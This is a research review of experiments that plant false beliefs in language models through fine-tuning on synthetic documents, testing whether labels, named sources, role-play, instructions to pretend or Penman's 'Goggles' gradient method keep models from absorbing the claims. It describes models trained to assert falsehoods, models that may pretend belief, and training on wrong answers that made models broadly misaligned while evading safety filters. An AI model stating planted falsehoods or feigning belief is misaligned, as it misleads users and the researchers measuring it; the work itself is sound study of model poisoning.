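A critic of earlier SDF work made the same objection using a more direct prompt. The critic fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents, three times over, to plant the claim that honey spoils quickly because of its sugar. Honey in fact keeps well. The critic then told the original model to pretend that the claim was true and answer accordingly. The prompted model scored 100% on all four belief measures then in use, well above the fine-tuned model. Its scores stayed at or near 100% when the prompt also contained a warning about false training, or the true fact.

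One reply is that nobody told the fine-tuned model to pretend, and models usually answer direct questions sincerely. This seems right for a model in ordinary use, but it is less convincing when researchers repeatedly adjust a training method to raise its score on these measures, because the resulting method could teach the model to pretend.

Slocum and colleagues ran their own tests on the pretending model. It did well on the open and multiple-choice questions, but its score fell sharply when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. Their fine-tuned models changed little under the same instruction. The researchers then set up situations in which the false answer would cause somebody real harm, so that giving it conflicted with the model's training to avoid harm. For subtle and before-cutoff claims, the pretending model abandoned the false claim much more often than the fine-tuned model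 did.

These results conflict with those of the honey experiment on whether a warning is enough to end the pretence. The claims and the prompt wording differed, and either could be the reason. The critic had also tried a test based on harm, using the claim that bleach is a good sports drink. No version of the model recommended bleach often, and the pretending version recommended it most, about 20% of the time. However, the model fine-tuned on the bleach claim had also done badly on the ordinary open questions, so the test probably had little belief to detect.

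The robustness tests answer the objection only for prompted models. A prompted model has the instruction to pretend in its context, and a later instruction to be honest can override it. A model that had learned through training to state a claim without accepting it would have no such instruction in its context, so it might keep stating the claim even when told to be honest. The harm test and the probes offer some protection against mistaking this behavior for belief, but no single test rules it out.

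### Spread to other statements

A planted claim can also change a model's answers about other things. A smaller study tested this on Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, using three egregious claims: the one about baking temperature, one that a new dwarf planet was discovered in 2024, and one that the result of a calculation depends on where it is done. It used 40,000 to 80,000 synthetic documents per claim.

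The study measured belief with a probe alone. The probe takes the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones as its direction d, and scores a new statement with activation a as

$$\text{score} = \sigma(d \cdot a), \qquad d = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

where σ is the function from the toy model and scores run from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For each claim there were 20 statements that it made more likely without proving them, and the negations of those statements. For the dwarf planet, one such consequence was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. The table gives average scores before and after training.

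| Model and claim | The claim itself | Likely consequences | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, baking | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| 3B, dwarf planet | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| 3B, calculation | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
| 8B, baking | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| 8B, dwarf planet | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| 8B, calculation | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

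The probe's score for the claim rose in every case. In the smaller model, the scores for its consequences also rose, but the scores for unrelated control statements changed too, so part of the effect was not specific to the claim. The control scores were steadier in the larger model, where only the claim about calculation also raised the scores for its consequences. The claim about the dwarf planet is a poor test because the probe already scored it at 0.94 and 0.85 before training.

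The 8B baking result conflicts with what Slocum and colleagues found in a 70B model, whose planted beliefs affected its estimates of distantly related quantities. But they measured belief from the model's answers, and an answer can change without changing a probe's score for a separate statement.

The smaller study also found that the probe separated plain truths from plain falsehoods less well after training on a false claim. In the 8B model, the gap between their average scores fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on neutral or truthful dialogue did not change the gap, but training on a set of mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75. Much of the effect may therefore come from training on an unfamiliar kind of text rather than from the falsehood of the claim.

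Statements with extreme scores moved the most. Likely consequences that began near 0 rose furthest and those that began near 1 tended to fall, so confidence before training didn't keep them in place. This fits the toy model, where a more surprising falsehood moves the model's own view further. The trend could also arise because extreme scores have more room to move back towards the middle. The control statements showed no such trend, which is evidence against this second explanation but doesn't rule it out.

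### Stating a falsehood without believing it

Fine-tuning can make a model assert falsehoods while its other responses still favour the truth. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports rules. They had a model write the answers and then rewrite each one three times, making it more wrong each time. Another model rated the answers, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. For example, an answer at the lowest level places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and one at the highest says it is floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

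Three measures of belief gave conflicting results for the same models after training. The models' answers to new questions were about as inaccurate as the training data. But when the researchers offered six options, one of them true, the models still gave the true one more probability than the wrong ones. A truth probe was worse at distinguishing true answers from the kind of wrong answer used in training.

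The models had probably learned a general habit of answering wrongly more than any particular false belief, since their wrong answers to the new questions did not appear in any training example. An SDF corpus is very different, because thousands of its documents support the same claim and are consistent with each other.

Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make a model broadly misaligned, meaning that it gives harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found the same effect with wrong answers that contained nothing harmful. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% when the training answers were mildly wrong to over 60% when they were most wrong. In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned it became after training.

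The highest level of wrongness is also the most absurd, so this experiment can't separate the effect of disbelief from that of training on nonsense. A second experiment comes closer by changing one fact at a time. The researchers screened 20 candidate facts and kept the 12 that the model clearly held to be true before training, among them the result of the Brexit referendum and Germany's legalisation of cannabis. For each fact they wrote 120 questions and produced two sets of false answers:

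- For the instructed-false set, a system prompt told the model to answer questions on the topic incorrectly, always on the basis of the false claim, and never to admit that the claim was false.
- For the immersive-false set, the system prompt described a world in which the claim was true, with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be so.

The system prompts, which contained an instruction to lie or a description of another world, were removed before fine-tuning, so the models trained only on questions and answers. Any difference between the two sets had to come from the wording of the answers.

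To measure how much of the original belief remained, the researchers compared truth-probe scores after training:

$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\text{mean score (true version)} - \text{mean score (false version)}}{\text{standard deviation on unrelated prompts}}$$

A positive value means that the probe still ranks the truth above the planted claim, and a negative value means the reverse. The probe showed differences between the models that direct questions would have missed, because all the models asserted the false claim in their answers. Most models trained on the immersive-false set ended below zero, while training on the instructed-false set left more of the original belief in place.

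The models that kept more of the true belief were also more misaligned. On questions from the earlier misalignment research, the correlation was 0.96 for the instructed-false models and, excluding an outlier claim about Pluto, 0.80 for the immersive-false models. On those questions, the instructed-false model was more misaligned than the immersive-false model for all 12 facts. On a second set of questions, from the UK's AI Security Institute, it was more misaligned for 11 facts, and the two were about equal for a claim about mitochondria. The gap was wide for some facts and almost zero for others.

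Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that misalignment comes from the conflict between what a model asserts and what it still represents as true. The results fit that explanation but don't prove it, because the experiment covers only 12 facts and the two sets of answers differ in wording as well as in how well they get the model to believe the claim. Even at the same level of remaining belief, the instructed-false models were more misaligned, so something besides belief must contribute.

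Loss of ability is an unlikely explanation. These checks were reported for two facts, Brexit and the cannabis law. In both cases, the instructed-false models kept their general knowledge but followed instructions somewhat less well than models trained on the true version.

Screening the data in advance would not have revealed the problem. Llama Guard, a safety filter, flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any false set it screened, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.25%. Both flagged more than three quarters of the answers in openly harmful data. A simple classifier based on word counts could tell instructed-false from immersive-false answers with 89% accuracy when trained on the same facts, but its accuracy on a new fact fell to about 60%, not far above chance.

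The side effect may depend on the form of the training. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models only with LoRA on question-and-answer pairs, not on synthetic documents. If disbelief causes the side effect, training on synthetic documents that support a plausible claim should harm alignment less than training on chat answers that flatly repeat it, because the documents would lead the model to accept the claim. Egregious claims would be a greater risk, since models trained on them can still recognise the truth.

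## Experiments that label a false statement or attribute it to a speaker

A false statement in ordinary text often comes with words that give a reader reason to doubt it, such as a speaker's name or a notice that the text is fiction. A model that used these words in training could learn the text without adopting the claim. In the experiments covered here, the false statement counts toward the loss, so only the words around it could keep the model from adopting the claim.

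Those words can do quite different jobs, and it is easy to confuse them:

| Form | Example | What the form conveys about the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Named source | "The county survey gives 1990 as the year the bridge opened." | somebody respectable vouches for it |
| Label of falsehood | "The following page is false. The bridge opened in 1990." | it is untrue |
| Quoted speech | "Mara says the bridge opened in 1990." | Mara asserts it, and may be right or wrong |
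| Role-play | The model, speaking as Mara: "The bridge opened in 1990." | it belongs to a character, whom a prompt usually describes |

The experiments test named sources, labels and role-play. None tests quoted speech on its own, so they provide only indirect evidence about Mara's sentence.

### Real, invented and missing sources

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model learns a false claim more readily from documents that cite respectable sources. They had Claude make small revisions to a finished set of synthetic documents to produce three versions: one citing well-known people and institutions, one citing believable invented ones, and one naming none. The type of source made no difference to how strongly the models believed the planted claims.

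Another version of the documents used everyday language instead of technical language, which lowered belief on some tests. The drop appeared mainly when the model had to choose between full descriptions of the true and false worlds, which are themselves highly technical. The cause isn't clear, because the plainer documents also tended to be more generic.

All these documents supported the claim, and none of the revisions made a source look unreliable. The experiment therefore shows that a source's good reputation has little effect when thousands of documents agree, but it did not test whether a bad reputation would make the model less likely to learn the claim. Earlier researchers found that models can learn which sources to trust when the training data also show which ones are right, but these documents contained no such evidence.

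### Documents that open with a warning

In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues began every synthetic document with a one-sentence warning that it was synthetic and had been included in the training data to make language models "believe something false". A longer version of the warning also summarised the invented story and identified the untrue parts.

Both warnings reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. More conspicuous warnings did no better, including one that described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

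The models understood the warnings, and when asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, they easily picked out the disclaimer and recognised the documents as false. Even without a warning, the original Llama model rated the synthetic documents on many of the topics as very likely machine-written, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. Training the model first on 40,000 paraphrases of an article explaining synthetic document finetuning (SDF) didn't weaken the effect of later training on false claims either.

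Training also probably does not ignore the start of a document, since the tag that opens Slocum and colleagues' usual documents reduces salience. A few words at the start can therefore change what a model learns from the rest.

The training objective may explain why warnings fail. The text after a warning is the same as it would be without one, so connecting the warning with the claims does little to help the model predict the next word. In Sutradhar and Roger's method, by contrast, the claim in the tagged block does help the model predict the document that follows, and the belief rate for claims placed in the prompt keeps rising as the training covers more facts. This explanation fits both results, but neither experiment tested it.

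### Negation neglect in a smaller model

Penman found the same failure in Qwen3-8B, a model with about a ninth as many parameters as the Llama model. Penman calls it negation neglect and credits the name to Mayne and colleagues, who also created the documents for two of the tests. According to Penman, Mayne and colleagues found that labels fail for behaviour as well as for facts. A model fine-tuned on examples of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden showed the behaviour nearly as often as one trained on the same examples without the label.

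The labels in Penman's experiment were several sentences long and came before and after each document. One calls the scenario "wholly imaginary from beginning to end" and says that no reader should treat any of it as an account of real events.

Penman used four sets of false claims:

- Sheeran: the singer Ed Sheeran won the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The roughly 10,000 documents include Reddit threads about whether he should have spent £4 million on a training facility.
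- Dentist: about 10,000 documents describe Brennan Reeve Holloway, an invented dentist in Portland.
- Novelists: each of 24 invented novelists has one paragraph of text and five paraphrases of it.
- Mixed: 50 invented subjects from 50 different fields have the same short form.

Training on Sheeran or the dentist lasted 656 steps, with ordinary text mixed in at a one-to-one ratio. Each novelist and each mixed subject had a separate training run of 20 steps. Penman then asked questions about the claim and had a language model sort the answers. A coherent answer that treated the claim as false counted as resisting it. An answer that took the claim for granted counted as absorbing it, even if the answer never stated it. For example, making up opening hours for the dentist's practice counted as absorbing the claim that the dentist existed.

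The table gives the share of answers that resisted the claim. "Goggles" is Penman's method for changing the gradient, and in-context distillation is an existing method used for comparison.

| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| documents without labels | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| documents with labels | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| no labels, Goggles with "fictional" frame | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
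| no labels, Goggles with "Redwood" frame | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| in-context distillation | 95% | 100% | – | – |

The labels made almost no difference. On average, the models resisted in about 9% of answers after training on labelled documents and 15% after training on unlabelled ones. The labels may have helped a little on the mixed subjects. For the dentist, the model resisted less with labels than without, though the unlabelled figure is uncertain by 20 percentage points either way.

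The novelists are a particularly clean test of the labels because Qwen3-8B's earlier training couldn't have included anything about them. It could only have learned from the label that they were invented, yet it treated them as fictional in only 1% of answers. One weakness is that the original Qwen3-8B judged the answers about the novelists and the mixed subjects, while the stronger GPT-5.5 judged the other two sets.

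In the toy model, such a label would have a signal strength c close to 0.

The Sheeran result doesn't fit easily with Slocum and colleagues' finding that warnings weaken belief in egregious claims, because a pop star winning an Olympic sprint is implausible. The two experiments used models of very different sizes, and they also labeled the claims and scored the answers differently. Any of these differences could explain the discrepancy.

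There is some evidence against Penman's guess that labels fail because they make up too small a share of the tokens. Slocum and colleagues found that longer warnings worked no better than a single-sentence warning. But all of these labels were outside the text they described. "Mara says" is much shorter but is in the same sentence as the false year, so the models might respond to it differently.

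### Changing the gradient instead of the text

Goggles is a set of small networks that change the gradient during fine-tuning so that the model learns to treat a document's content as fictional, even though the document has no label. Penman uses the term "epistemic frame" for a model's attitude toward the truth of what it reads. Each frame has its own Goggles.

The networks work alongside LoRA, and each update goes as follows:

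1. The model processes an unlabelled document, and the training program computes the usual loss and its gradient.
2. At each weight matrix that has a LoRA, a small network reads three signals for every token: the activations going into the matrix, the gradient arriving at its output, and what the LoRA currently contributes. The last signal lets the network hold back if the LoRA has already learned the frame.
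3. From these signals, the network computes a suggested correction for each token, in the same shape as the LoRA's own gradient.
4. The program averages the corrections over the tokens and adds the result to the ordinary gradient. The optimiser then updates the LoRA.

In symbols,

$$\phi_k = \text{Adam}(\phi_{k-1},\; g_k + \hat r_k)$$

where $\phi_k$ is the LoRA after step k, $g_k$ is the ordinary gradient, $\hat r_k$ is the correction and Adam is the optimiser. Goggles plays no part once training ends, and the finished LoRA works like any other.

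The networks first have to learn which corrections produce the frame. Penman gave the original model a source text, a note saying that the text was fictional and a question about it, and stored the answers as a target. A fresh LoRA then trained on the same kind of text through Goggles, without the note. The training program compared the resulting model's answers with the stored ones and adjusted Goggles to reduce

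$$L(\psi) = \sum_s \bigl[\text{KL}_{\text{claim}}(\phi_s) + \lambda\, \text{KL}_{\text{locality}}(\phi_s)\bigr]$$

Here ψ are the weights of the Goggles networks, and $\phi_s$ is the LoRA after a short stretch of training starting at step s. KL measures how far the model's token probabilities are from those of the stored answers. The first term covers questions about the invented claims. The second covers unrelated questions, which the model should answer as it did before, so that it doesn't start calling everything fictional. Penman set λ, the weight on the second term, to 1.

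To find out how a correction affects later answers, the program has to trace its effect through the LoRA's training steps. Tracing a whole training run would take too much memory, so the program traces only two three-step stretches in every 20 steps. The LoRA runs start short and lengthen as Goggles improves, up to 300 steps.

The training data contained about 40,000 generated documents on 4,000 subjects, and four of Mayne and colleagues' six scenarios. The other two, Sheeran and the dentist, were left for testing. Training one Goggles took about 12 hours on 16 H100 processors, or about 190 processor-hours. Evaluations that Penman could have skipped took about 15% of that time.

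Penman's headline figure of 91% resistance matches the table's average over both frames, while the "fictional" frame alone averages 88%. An appendix gives 90% instead of 94% for that frame on Sheeran. The error ranges come from reshuffling the documents for a single trained Goggles, so they don't show how much the results would vary if Penman trained it again.

The "Redwood" frame describes the text as a test inserted by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Models trained with this frame named Redwood as the source in 79% of the answers that resisted the dentist claim and in 10% of those that resisted the Sheeran claim. They never mentioned Redwood when answering unrelated questions. A model can therefore learn a claim together with its supposed origin when it is trained to do so.

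Goggles doesn't seem to cause general damage. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness, and GPQA, which tests scientific knowledge, stayed within the margin of error. Answers about the real-world background to the invented claims changed barely more than after ordinary fine-tuning, and only slightly more with the Redwood frame.

In-context distillation did at least as well on the two claims where Penman tried it. This method trains the model on the documents and, in the same run, trains it to match answers written with the fictional note in context, so it is close to training on the correct answers. It needs new questions and answers for each subject, while a finished Goggles can be applied to new documents immediately.

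Both methods show that Qwen3-8B can learn a document's content and also that it is fictional. Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled text doesn't produce this result, just as the toy model didn't find the separating solution when trained on Mara's statement alone.

### How well the frame lasts

Penman reports that the frame persists under further training that pushes the model back towards the claim. In the runs of 656 steps, each batch of Sheeran documents pushed the model towards believing in the medal, but resistance rose early and stayed high until the end. These runs were more than twice as long as any that Goggles had trained on. A version of Goggles trained only on runs of 20 steps did much worse, with 32% resistance on Sheeran and a collapse in general ability.

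But Goggles was correcting the gradient from the planted documents throughout. Penman reports no run in which training on the Sheeran documents continued after Goggles was switched off. The result shows that Goggles keeps working for hundreds of steps, but it is weak evidence about whether a frame would last through later training without Goggles.

Penman, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, tested Goggles on one base model and only with LoRA. Each new frame, base model or LoRA configuration needs another full round of training. Penman warns that the frame doesn't appear if the learning rate is lower than the one used to train Goggles. But the frame still appeared in the long runs, which used a tenth of that rate, so the number of steps may matter too.

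LoRAs trained through Goggles also changed the model much more than ordinary ones. The largest singular value of their updates, which measures the biggest change in any one direction, averaged 43, compared with 3.5 for ordinary LoRAs. Penman could cap this value at 3.35 without losing much resistance, so the method doesn't seem to need such large changes.

### An instruction to pretend

Slocum and colleagues found one kind of text that did prevent a model from believing the false claims it was trained on. They fine-tuned the model on chats that opened with a system prompt that set out the false story, labeled it false and instructed the model to pretend it was true. When they tested the model without the prompt, it did not believe the claims, including the plausible ones.

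In synthetic chats, a warning at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply weakened belief only in the egregious claims, so the chat format alone was not enough to produce this result.

The instruction wasn't enough by itself either. Adding it to the top of ordinary synthetic documents prevented belief in the egregious claims and substantially lowered scores when the model had to choose between descriptions of the true and false worlds. But only the instruction and the chat format together prevented belief in every kind of claim.

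Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes training change a part of the model that handles role-play, rather than the part that answers truthfully. This is conjecture, since they inferred it from the models' answers and didn't look inside the model for such a part.

### Training a model to speak as a character

If role-play protects a model's beliefs, a model trained to speak as Charles Darwin should be able to defend Victorian science without accepting it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with ten historical figures and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. They chose historical characters because it is fairly clear both what such people believed and what a modern model knows. The statements for Darwin include these:

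| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | An aether transmits light. | The Sun orbits the Earth. |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection. | The continents drift. |

The main comparison is between false statements Darwin accepted and false statements he didn't. If training simply made the model more accepting of falsehoods, it would accept both kinds more readily, whereas if training gave it Darwin's beliefs, this would happen only for the statements he accepted.

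Sturgeon and colleagues produced the characters in Llama 3.3 70B by four methods, and repeated the main tests in Qwen3-8B:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, period, style and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers in the prompt gave facts about the character's life without naming them.
- Fine-tuning with LoRA used 300 replies in the character's voice.
- Open Character Training started from a written account of the character's voice and worldview. It trained the model to prefer answers that fitted this account to its own usual answers, and then fine-tuned it on self-descriptions in character.

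For comparison, they tested models that training on bad medical advice had made broadly misaligned, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

The system prompt and fine-tuning both got the models to play their characters convincingly. When asked about their identity, the fine-tuned Llama models answered in character 98% of the time, and the prompted models always did.

To measure belief, the researchers used a truth probe and rescaled its scores so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and ordinary true ones averaged 1. They also put one of the character's false beliefs into the model's mouth as its previous reply, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A separate question tested whether the model would reason from the false belief. The results for Llama were:

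| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the falsehood | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine-tuning on 300 replies | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned models usually backed down when challenged, often while staying in character. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the Darwin model first asserted that the aether carries light. When challenged, it replied that it was not a physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty.

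The role still had some effect. The fine-tuned models defended 14% of the false beliefs that suited their characters, compared with 0.5% of other falsehoods. But they defended 65% of the true statements their characters would have accepted. They were also more likely to defend statements with higher probe scores, which suggests that the two measures partly reflect the same thing.

Open Character Training went further on Llama, making the models also deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The 0.12 in the table may not be a simple rise, because elsewhere the paper uses the same figure for the gap between the two kinds of false statement. The row for bad medical advice isn't directly comparable with the others, because those models were tested on different statements. Their probe figure comes from falsehoods about historical atrocities and the people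 responsible for them.

Claude wrote the 300 training replies in answer to general questions that were the same for every character, such as "Who are you?" and one about a smell that brings back a place. The replies taught the model how Darwin talks but didn't drill it on the false statements used in the tests, so the result for ordinary fine-tuning is weaker evidence about Mara than it might appear from the table.

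### Why documents and role-play may differ

The synthetic documents repeated their claims far more than the character replies did. This may explain the difference, but that is conjecture. Sturgeon and colleagues trained further models on 4,000 and 7,049 replies in the voice of Ada Lovelace, and the models still defended at most 10% of her false beliefs. A shortage of training examples therefore can't be the whole explanation, but having more replies doesn't necessarily mean that any one falsehood is repeated more often. Slocum and colleagues' chats did repeat their claims, and they planted beliefs even with a warning attached. They failed to do so only when the model was instructed to pretend.

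Another possible explanation is that the model already represents the character before fine-tuning. Sturgeon and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning makes the model use what it learned about Darwin in its original training, while emergent misalignment changes its wider view of the world. This fits their finding that the direction separating true from false statements inside the model moved less after fine-tuning on the 300 replies (a cosine similarity with the original of 0.97 at one layer and 0.82 at a deeper one) than after training on bad medical advice (0.58 at the deeper layer). But Open Character Training moved the direction furthest (0.40) while raising probe scores less than the medical advice did, so the size of this movement is a poor guide to how far a model's beliefs have changed. The hypothesis would also fit the toy model with a strong signal for the speaker. However, neither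 the similarities nor the toy model shows where the character's beliefs are stored, and the hypothesis doesn't cover Mara, a character the model had not learned about before fine-tuning.

The first-person voice itself is a poor explanation, because the bad medical advice was also written as replies from the assistant, and training on it raised probe scores the most. Those replies did not, however, include a separate character or an instruction to pretend.

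The system prompt may also protect the model in a simpler way. If the prompt already sets out the false story, the model can copy the answer from it, which leaves little gradient to change the model's weights. This follows from the training objective, but nobody tested it in these experiments. The long warnings on Slocum and colleagues' documents also summarised the false story, and the models still came to believe it. Copying therefore can't be a complete explanation, unless the summary counted toward the loss and taught the models the claim.

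Finally, the tests differed. Slocum and colleagues removed the instruction to pretend before they asked about the claim. Sturgeon and colleagues kept the character's prompt in place for the fine-tuned models, so their challenge tests measure how firmly the model holds a belief while it is playing Darwin. They don't test whether the same model, without that prompt, would bring up the aether when a user asks how light travels.

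## Experiments in which the training data also supply the truth

A label can mark a claim as false, but it doesn't supply the truth. Training data often contain the truth as well, and what a model can learn from it depends on which facts it covers. Suppose the data include "Mara says the bridge opened in 1990", which is wrong. Three kinds of true text could accompany it:

| True text about | Example | What a model could learn |
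|---|---|---|
| the same fact | "The bridge opened in 1974." | the right year for the bridge |
| other facts Mara got wrong | "Mara says the church dates from 1850. The church dates from 1790." | that Mara's dates are unreliable, including the ones nobody corrects |
| something unrelated | an accurate article about volcanoes | perhaps a general habit of accuracy, but nothing about Mara |

In the toy model, stating the bridge's real year corrected the answer about the bridge but did not protect against Mara's error about the mill. To avoid that error, a model would have to learn something about Mara.

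### Two answers to the same problem

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, generated 5,000 mathematical problems and trained small transformers from scratch on text that solved each problem twice, once correctly and once with an error. The text did not attribute the solutions to speakers or mark which one was correct. In one version the errors were random, and in the other each type of problem had a single false rule that produced all its errors.

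The main measure is the share of probability that goes to the correct solution:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

The sum runs over every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its data scores 50%.

| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule, solutions of equal length |
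|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 49.3% |

Only the largest model leaned towards the truth, and only when the errors were random rather than produced by a consistent false rule. The smaller models' figures are low partly because those models also assigned probability to wrong solutions that were absent from their training data.

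Researchers more often compare the correct answer with just one wrong answer. On that test, the 86-million-parameter model ranked the correct solution higher in 87% of pairs. Such results can be misleading. Suppose that half the records about a bridge give the year 1974 and the other half are split evenly among ten wrong years. A model that copies these frequencies gives 1974 a probability of 0.5 and each wrong year 0.05. The correct year wins every pairwise comparison because it is ten times as likely as any single wrong year, but the model still gives a wrong year half the time. If all the wrong records give 1990 instead, the two years are equally likely.

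Scattered mistakes by many people are therefore less of a problem than one mistake that Mara repeats. One exception is that models preferred the truth over a false rule that spoiled only the first multiplication in each solution, with a correct share of 55.6% at the largest of the four sizes. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. In models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct share also depended on how the wrong answers in the corpus were chosen. It fell from 55% to 43% when the models could learn how those answers were chosen.

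These models were trained from scratch, whereas a fine-tuned model may already have learned the right answer. Their training text also had no attribution like "Mara says", which would let a model learn both answers without conflict.

Including a falsehood and its correction in the same document may also help a model balance what it learned in training against what a prompt contains. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2026) reports that a robust balance emerges only if the training documents repeat information, contradict themselves to a moderate degree and cover some facts much more than others. This finding concerns how a model handles conflicting sources when it answers, and it doesn't show that the model ends up with the right year in its weights.

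### Frequency, style and order

What a model learned in pretraining also interferes with correcting it in fine-tuning. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-Neo and GPT-J models on facts and counted how often pairs of words appeared in the same document in the Pile, the text collection used to train them. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, gave Google instead of Nokia as the owner of Bell Labs. Bell Labs appeared with Google 5,167 times and with Nokia 1,744 times.

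Fine-tuning on 70% of the facts raised accuracy on the other 30%, but the models still did worse on facts whose words seldom appeared together. This was also true within the fine-tuning set, although all but the smallest model memorised most of it. Kang and Choi then removed facts whose words often appeared together, which helped the models learn the rare facts left in the set. As with the toy model's corrections, the benefit didn't extend to rare facts outside the set.

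The counts don't depend on what the documents claim. A page explaining that the bridge did not open in 1990 still mentions the bridge and 1990 together, so a correction that repeats Mara's year could strengthen the link it is meant to weaken. This is an inference from a correlation, and Kang and Choi didn't test such corrections. Their models are also old, but newer models may have the same problem. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) covers 22 models and reports a similar preference in multiple-choice questions.

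When two conflicting claims are equally common in the training data, their style can affect which one a model favors. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of details, such as birth date, university and employer. They wrote five biographies for each set, with a different style for each of the two sets, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on all of them. They then checked which version of each detail had the higher probability under the model.

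The model preferred the version from newspaper-style text to the one from novel-style text in 63.9% of cases, where no preference would give 50%. It preferred the version from well-spelled text to the one from misspelled text in 59.5%. The preference for newspapers remained when the test sentences were phrased like a novel, so the model wasn't just matching the style of the question. Larger Pythia models had a stronger preference for newspapers over social media. A correction in the tone of a reference work may therefore have a modest advantage over Mara's remark in a casual chat, but a politician's false claim in a newspaper would have the same advantage over a casual correction.

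Li and colleagues mixed the two versions in one training set, so their results don't show what happens if the model learns the falsehood first and is trained on the correction only in a later round, or the reverse.

### Learning which sources to trust

The main evidence on whether a model learns to distrust a source from its other errors comes from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open model, on facts about 4,000 famous people, whose names they replaced with random strings. A definition such as "Define xyz Cleopatra" reveals who a string stands for, and a separate training example might ask what xyz did and give the answer "Queen". The experiment has two sources, each marked by its own random six-letter tag in place of the word "Define". Here are the main groups:

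| Stage | Tag on the definition | Answers in the training data | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reliable | agree with the definition | 25% |
| 1 | unreliable | contradict the definition | 25% |
| 1 | no definition | given | 10% |
| 2 | reliable | none | 8% |
| 2 | unreliable | none | 8% |
| 2 | new | none | 8% |

In the first stage, the answers show which tag to trust. In the second, the model trains on new definitions without answers, so the tag is the only clue to whether they are right. The researchers ask questions about the people in the second stage and count an answer as correct if it fits the definition. If the model had learned nothing about the tags, it would answer equally well for both tags.

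The model did better on definitions with the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, and the sizes appear only in charts. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. Its training loss was nearly the same for both, so the loss alone would not have shown that the model was learning more from definitions with the reliable tag.

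In the Mara example, the tag corresponds to the speaker, the definition to her claim, and the answers to statements about the world elsewhere in the data. In the first stage, the model trains for 20 epochs on 1,000 of her false claims and five answers contradicting each one. The second stage contains new claims by Mara, with no answers to correct them.

The first stage also shows that a falsehood can still have some effect on the facts that corrections cover. The model answered slightly less accurately about people with a false definition than about people with no definition, even though it had trained on the same number of true answers about both groups. When asked directly who a string stood for, it sometimes gave the name from the false definition, but never the name of the person whose life the training answers described. The training answers corrected the definition only indirectly,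 like text that mentions the bridge's fortieth anniversary in 2014 but never states the year 1974.

### How robust the effect is

The effect depended on how consistently each tag indicated reliability. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied the share of definitions that matched their tag, meaning true for the reliable tag and false for the unreliable one. At 50%, the tags carried no information and the model ignored them. As the share rose, the model treated the two tags more differently. At 95%, it accepted false definitions from the mostly reliable source more readily than true ones from the mostly unreliable source, even though the training answers contradicted those false definitions. A speaker's good record can therefore make a model more likely to accept the speaker's occasional mistakes, even when the training data also correct them.

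The effect also depended on word order, and appeared clearly only when the person's name came last, as in "Define xyz Cleopatra". When the name came before the string, the model did poorly on direct questions regardless of the tag. This matches the reversal failures found in other fine-tuning experiments. "Mara says the bridge opened in 1990" has the favourable order, with the speaker first and the claimed year last.

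The effect became noticeable in Pythia models at about 1 billion parameters, and it also appeared in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. It appeared again on a second dataset about films, books and other works, but looked smaller on ordinary questions. Results for T5-3B were unclear. This model has a separate encoder for its input, and the loss covered only its output, which was the person's name. The tag and the string served only as context. This resembles a partial mask on Mara's sentence, but the different architecture could equally explain the result.

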